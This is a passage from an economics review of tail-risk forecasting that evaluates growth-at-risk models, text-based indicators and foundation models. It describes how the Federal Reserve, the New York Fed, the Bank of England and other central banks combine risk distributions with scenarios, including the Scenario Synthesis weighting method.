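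However, the gain falls to 0.03% when the index receives the same penalty as the 123 series. The penalty shrinks the index's coefficient to 7% of its usual size in the lower quantiles and to less than 0.1% in the centre. Ortiz and Rodrigo argue that a penalty meant for 123 overlapping series would suppress any single predictor, however useful. They are right, and ridge had a similar effect on the NFCI in the Cleveland Fed study. But a forecaster has to decide in advance which variables to exempt from the penalty, and most other measures from the same minutes, including the committee's stated balance of risks, did not clearly improve the forecasts. The evidence also comes from one country, and because the forecast periods overlap, the 70 outcomes contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

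### The tone of company reports

Isler's *Words Matter* (2025) measures tone in about 767,000 annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2024. Isler counts the positive and negative words in each report using a dictionary made for financial language. The tone measure is the percentage change in the share of positive words from the same quarter a year earlier, minus the percentage change in the share of negative words. A weekly index averages this measure across companies, giving more weight to those with a higher stock market value.

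In forecasts of the 5th percentile of growth one quarter ahead, the model with the tone index had a 31% lower loss than the model with the weekly NFCI (p = 0.077). In recession quarters, its loss was 12% lower, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

This gain is in the tail, but it is weak evidence that company reports help predict recessions. Isler estimates each model on the previous 80 quarters, which leaves about 40 quarters to forecast, from 2015 to 2024. The 2020 recession should therefore be the only one in the test, although Isler also lists those of 2001 and 2008–09. If the test includes two recession quarters, they account for nearly three-quarters of the tone model's total loss but only about a fifth of its advantage. Most of the advantage would then come from the other quarters, where a model can lower its loss by avoiding a needlessly low 5th percentile.

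The 31% gain is also the best of several results. The gain was 20% with all company filings instead of a selected set. Isler reports that the chosen number of weekly lags and the 80-quarter window performed best, so the design may be partly tuned to the test period. Ortiz and Rodrigo's smaller gains are more convincing because they fixed their design in advance and used a much richer benchmark.

### Trees, neural networks and foundation models

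More flexible models have improved tail forecasts less consistently than more data has. Chi and colleagues found that neural networks added little to linear models for unemployment. In Kobayashi and colleagues' test, the tree model beat linear quantile regressions one quarter ahead, but this advantage depended on 2020. The linear regressions had usually done better until then.

Time-series foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on many series from different fields. A forecaster can apply one to a new series without re-estimating it. In principle, this could ease the shortage of tail outcomes, as pooling countries does, because the model has already learned from sharp falls and rebounds in other series. None of the studies above tests such a model.

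A model whose training data run to 2024 would be difficult to test fairly on 2020. It may already have learned from US unemployment in April 2020, so its forecast for that month would not be out of sample. A forecaster could instead test it only on months after its training data end, but two years of monthly data should contain only about one outcome above a correct 95th percentile.

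## How do central banks use these forecasts?

Central banks use tail forecasts mainly to describe the risks around a point forecast made by other means. The banks' tools are simpler than most research models and use only a few predictors. In 2020, Federal Reserve staff stopped trusting some of these forecasts. Several central banks have since made more use of scenarios, which describe possible paths for the economy but usually come without probabilities.

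### The Federal Reserve staff's risk exhibit

Before each meeting of the Fed's policy committee, staff at the Federal Reserve Board prepare a confidential briefing called the Tealbook, which the Board releases about five years later. Since 2017, the Tealbook has included an exhibit on how the risks to the staff forecast change over time, according to *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026). The staff use a method similar to quantile regression to relate their past forecast errors to four indices: real activity, inflation, financial conditions and macroeconomic uncertainty. The uncertainty index rises when new data differ greatly from what was expected.

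In April 2019, the staff added a two-year version, because the one-year exhibit could show balanced risks while they were worried about what might happen later. The two-year version forecasts the variables themselves instead of the staff's errors, and uses the probability of a recession implied by the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

The two versions disagreed just before the pandemic recession. In the Federal Reserve's Tealbook of 6 March 2020, the 95th percentile of the error in the one-year unemployment forecast was only +0.4 percentage points. The staff expected a rate of 3.5% at the end of the year, so this implied a one-in-twenty chance of a rate above roughly 3.9%. The actual rate averaged 6.7% in the fourth quarter.

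The two-year exhibit put the 95th percentile of unemployment at 7.9%, largely because the interest-rate model gave a 50% chance of a recession. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the same model had already given 48% in January and unemployment was back below 4% two years later.

The staff did not accept the one-year exhibit as it stood. They judged that the risks to growth were tilted substantially to the downside and wrote two scenarios for a wider outbreak. The severe scenario put unemployment at 4.3% in the second quarter and 5.8% in the fourth, but it actually averaged 13.0% and 6.7%. The scenario was fairly close for the end of the year but missed almost all of the spring rise in unemployment.

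### The suspension in May 2020

The one-year exhibit in the Federal Reserve's Tealbook had changed completely by the 29 May 2020 edition. The table shows quantiles of the error in the staff's one-year forecasts, in percentage points.

| Forecast error | 6 March | 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, median | −0.1 | +5.2 |
| Unemployment, 95th percentile | +0.4 | +16.6 |
| GDP growth, median | 0.0 | −4.5 |
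| GDP growth, 5th percentile | −1.8 | −14.7 |

The staff's forecast of 9.3% unemployment at the end of 2020 proved too high, but the May figures implied that it was probably about five points too low. The distribution had widened because the activity index had collapsed and the uncertainty index was far above its 2007–09 recession level. Extreme inputs had the same effect on the growth forecast that Caldara, Scotti and Zhong's model produced that July.

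The staff still printed the one-year exhibit, with a warning that the data behind it contained nothing comparable to the pandemic. But they left out the two-year exhibit, explaining in a footnote that they did not find its distributions reliable in the circumstances. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how implausible those distributions were. The staff also withheld the confidence intervals they usually draw around their projections.

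The same Tealbook included a growth-at-risk estimate based on one financial and one macroeconomic indicator. It gave a 25% chance that US GDP would shrink by more than 4.4% over the next 12 months. The staff cautioned that estimates of tail risk depend on a few highly influential events.

They relied on scenarios for the outlook itself, and considered a second wave of infections as plausible as their baseline. The table shows the unemployment rate in the last quarter of each year.

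| Path | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| Second waves | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| Early moderation | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Depression | 20.7% | 18.2% |
| Actual | 6.7% | 4.2% |

Unemployment ended both years below even the most optimistic path, so the scenarios erred in the same direction as the exhibit. However, the scenarios were easier to revise, because staff could use reasoning that a statistical model cannot directly use. By September, Federal Reserve staff considered a second wave less likely than their baseline, because the summer's rise in infections had done little damage to the recovery. They also added a scenario in which there was lasting harm that the good data did not show.

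### Outlook-at-Risk

The New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* has been public since May 2023. On the third Wednesday of each month, the bank publishes new estimates of the distributions of GDP growth, unemployment and inflation a year ahead, including percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. The bank does not consider these estimates official.

The method follows Adams and colleagues' work on risks around a consensus forecast. The New York Fed's *Technical Background* (2023) explains that the consensus comes from the Blue Chip survey of economists, and that the model predicts the consensus's errors using only a European Central Bank index of stress in US financial markets. The New York Fed then fits a skewed t-distribution, as in other growth-at-risk work. Every three months it re-estimates the coefficients using all the data available by then, starting in 1980 for unemployment.

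The document describes no special treatment of 2020, such as dropping those months or giving them less weight, so the pandemic errors seem to count like any others. The design still limits their effect, because pinball loss reduces the influence of extreme outcomes and the collapse in output and jobs is never used as a predictor.

Because of the pandemic, all 12 monthly forecasts made from April 2019 to March 2020 put unemployment a year later much too low. By mid-2023, they were 12 of about 500 forecasts with known outcomes. By a rough calculation, if the 90th percentile of the errors were a constant, adding these 12 would raise it to about the 92nd percentile of the other errors. Most of the 12 were made when financial markets were calm, so they should mainly raise the estimated risk for calm periods.

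The New York Fed's example for November 2019 gives a 10% chance that growth would average less than −0.1% over the next four quarters. Growth averaged about −2.4%. In May 2023, the 10th percentile was −2.2%, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Look Out for Outlook-at-Risk* (2023). The Fed had raised interest rates by five percentage points in little more than a year, and the estimated risk to growth had increased substantially during 2022. Of the previous five periods of rising interest rates, only the one that began in 1987, the year of a stock market crash, had a similar increase in risk. *Look Out for Outlook-at-Risk* infers that the risk depends more on overall financial conditions than on how fast the Fed raises rates.

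The IMF introduced growth-at-risk in its October 2017 *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covered 21 economies. Central banks including the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Banque de France have since added similar models to their risk analysis.

### Tariffs and stagflation in 2025

Higher US tariffs in 2025 threatened to raise prices and slow growth at the same time. In *Soft Landing or Stagflation?*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Engstrom (2025) estimated the chances of three outcomes over the following four quarters.

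| Outcome | Inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Soft landing | 1.5% to 2.5% | Above 1% |
| Mild stagflation | Above 3% | Below 1%, unless severe |
| Severe stagflation | Above 4% | Below 0% |

Engstrom's model builds its forecasts from a mean and a distribution around it that changes over time. The mean comes from least-squares regressions on past data and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The model then splits the errors into supply shocks, which move growth and inflation in opposite directions, and demand shocks, which move them together. Each kind of shock has separate upside and downside volatility, which can rise after large shocks, as in a GARCH model. Engstrom leaves 2020 and 2021 out of the estimation so that they do not dominate the results.

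At the end of 2022, the model's estimated probability was about 35% for mild or severe stagflation and less than 5% for a soft landing. By the end of 2024, these probabilities were about 5% and 30%. The trend then reversed, and by mid-2025 mild stagflation was more likely than at the end of 2022, while a soft landing was notably less likely than at the end of 2024. The probability of severe stagflation rose much less than that of mild stagflation.

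This shift came almost entirely from a move in the centre of the distribution. Professional forecasters had raised their inflation forecasts and cut their growth forecasts, so the most likely outcome moved to inflation of about 3% and growth of about 1%. The distribution remained fairly narrow, even though market commentators emphasized uncertainty about the effects of the tariffs. Engstrom acknowledges that the model's estimate of uncertainty cannot rise until large forecast errors have occurred.

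The low probability of severe stagflation in mid-2025 is therefore only weakly reassuring. The model has the same limitation after a shock, when past errors can keep the distribution wide. The distribution was very wide at the end of 2022, after two years of large shocks, but growth and inflation in 2023 were both close to 3%. Inflation was slightly too high for a soft landing, but this was not stagflation.

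### The case for scenarios

In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which show a forecast distribution as shaded bands that widen into the future. In a 2024 review for the Bank, former Fed chair Ben Bernanke criticized these charts as hard to interpret and communicate. He recommended giving them less prominence and relying more on scenarios with an economic story.

A scenario that describes the cause of high inflation can help a committee prepare its response. A percentile of inflation does not identify the cause, but high inflation caused by an energy shortage may call for a different interest rate from high inflation caused by strong spending, even if the two are equally likely.

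The Bank of England started publishing scenarios regularly in November 2025. In April 2026, during an energy shock linked to the Middle East, it replaced its baseline forecast with three scenarios. It still publishes fan charts in its databank, but now bases them only on past forecast errors. The Bank of Canada had already replaced its baseline with two scenarios in April 2025 because it thought any single forecast would look too precise given the uncertainty about US trade policy. It did not give probabilities for the two scenarios.

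In a 2026 survey of 25 central banks, Bell and colleagues found that the share using scenarios had risen from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025, or from roughly six banks to eleven.

A committee that sees an alarming scenario will want to know how likely it is. Scenarios also tend to change from one meeting to the next, and staff rarely have formal rules for choosing them. If a pessimistic scenario disappears, a reader can't easily tell whether the risk has fallen or the staff have shifted their attention to something else.

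### Weighting scenarios to match a distribution

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues argue that central banks should combine the two approaches. Their method, Scenario Synthesis, treats the baseline and each scenario as a forecast distribution and mixes them:

mixture = w₀ × baseline + w₁ × scenario 1 + w₂ × scenario 2 + …

The weights are positive and add up to one. The economists choose them to make the mixture resemble a reference distribution, which could come from a growth-at-risk model, a survey or staff judgement. If f is the density of the mixture and p that of the reference, they measure the resemblance by

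∫ f(y) × p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy.

Suppose someone draws an outcome from the mixture, and an observer, starting from even odds, has to judge which distribution it came from. The integral is the average probability that the observer would give to the wrong distribution. It is 0.5 if the distributions are identical and close to zero if they barely overlap. A low score even with the best weights suggests that the scenarios leave out some important risk.

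The economists tested the method on the Fed staff's scenarios from December 2007, the month the recession began. As references, they used the New York Fed staff's own distribution, which implied a 25% chance that GDP would shrink in 2008, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which implied 7%.

| Path, with its growth forecast for 2008 | Weight using New York Fed distribution | Weight using survey |
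|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1.3%) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Stronger domestic demand (1.7%) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow (1.9%) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Credit crunch (−0.4%) | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Three other scenarios | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Measured against the New York Fed's distribution, the mixture scored 0.430, compared with 0.396 for the baseline alone. The mixture still had too little probability in the lower tail, because even the credit crunch scenario was mild. Revealing this shortfall is the method's most useful result, since it could have prompted the staff to write a harsher scenario.

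The weights are less informative. Many are equal because the economists do not let any scenario outweigh the baseline. This rule can also make the fit worse. With the survey as the reference, the "more room to grow" scenario scored 0.469 by itself, while the mixture scored only 0.452.

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues point out that the weights are generally not probabilities. They would be probabilities only if the scenarios and the reference came from the same model and the scenarios covered every possibility without overlapping. The staff's scenarios were single paths, so the economists had to give each one a distribution by shifting the baseline distribution.

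The choice of reference can change a scenario's weight a lot, even in calm times. For December 2018, a scenario of a recession caused by financial trouble had a weight of 7% with Outlook-at-Risk as the reference and 0.3% with the Board staff's exhibit. The economists recommend reporting the weights for each plausible reference and using the spread to measure how robust they are.

A Bank of England team has applied the method to the three scenarios of April 2026. At a three-year horizon, the weighted scenarios captured about 87% of the inflation risk implied by a survey of businesses. A survey may also be the safer reference after an extreme shock. In May 2020, matching scenarios to the Fed's two-year exhibit would have meant fitting them to a distribution that Fed staff had just rejected.
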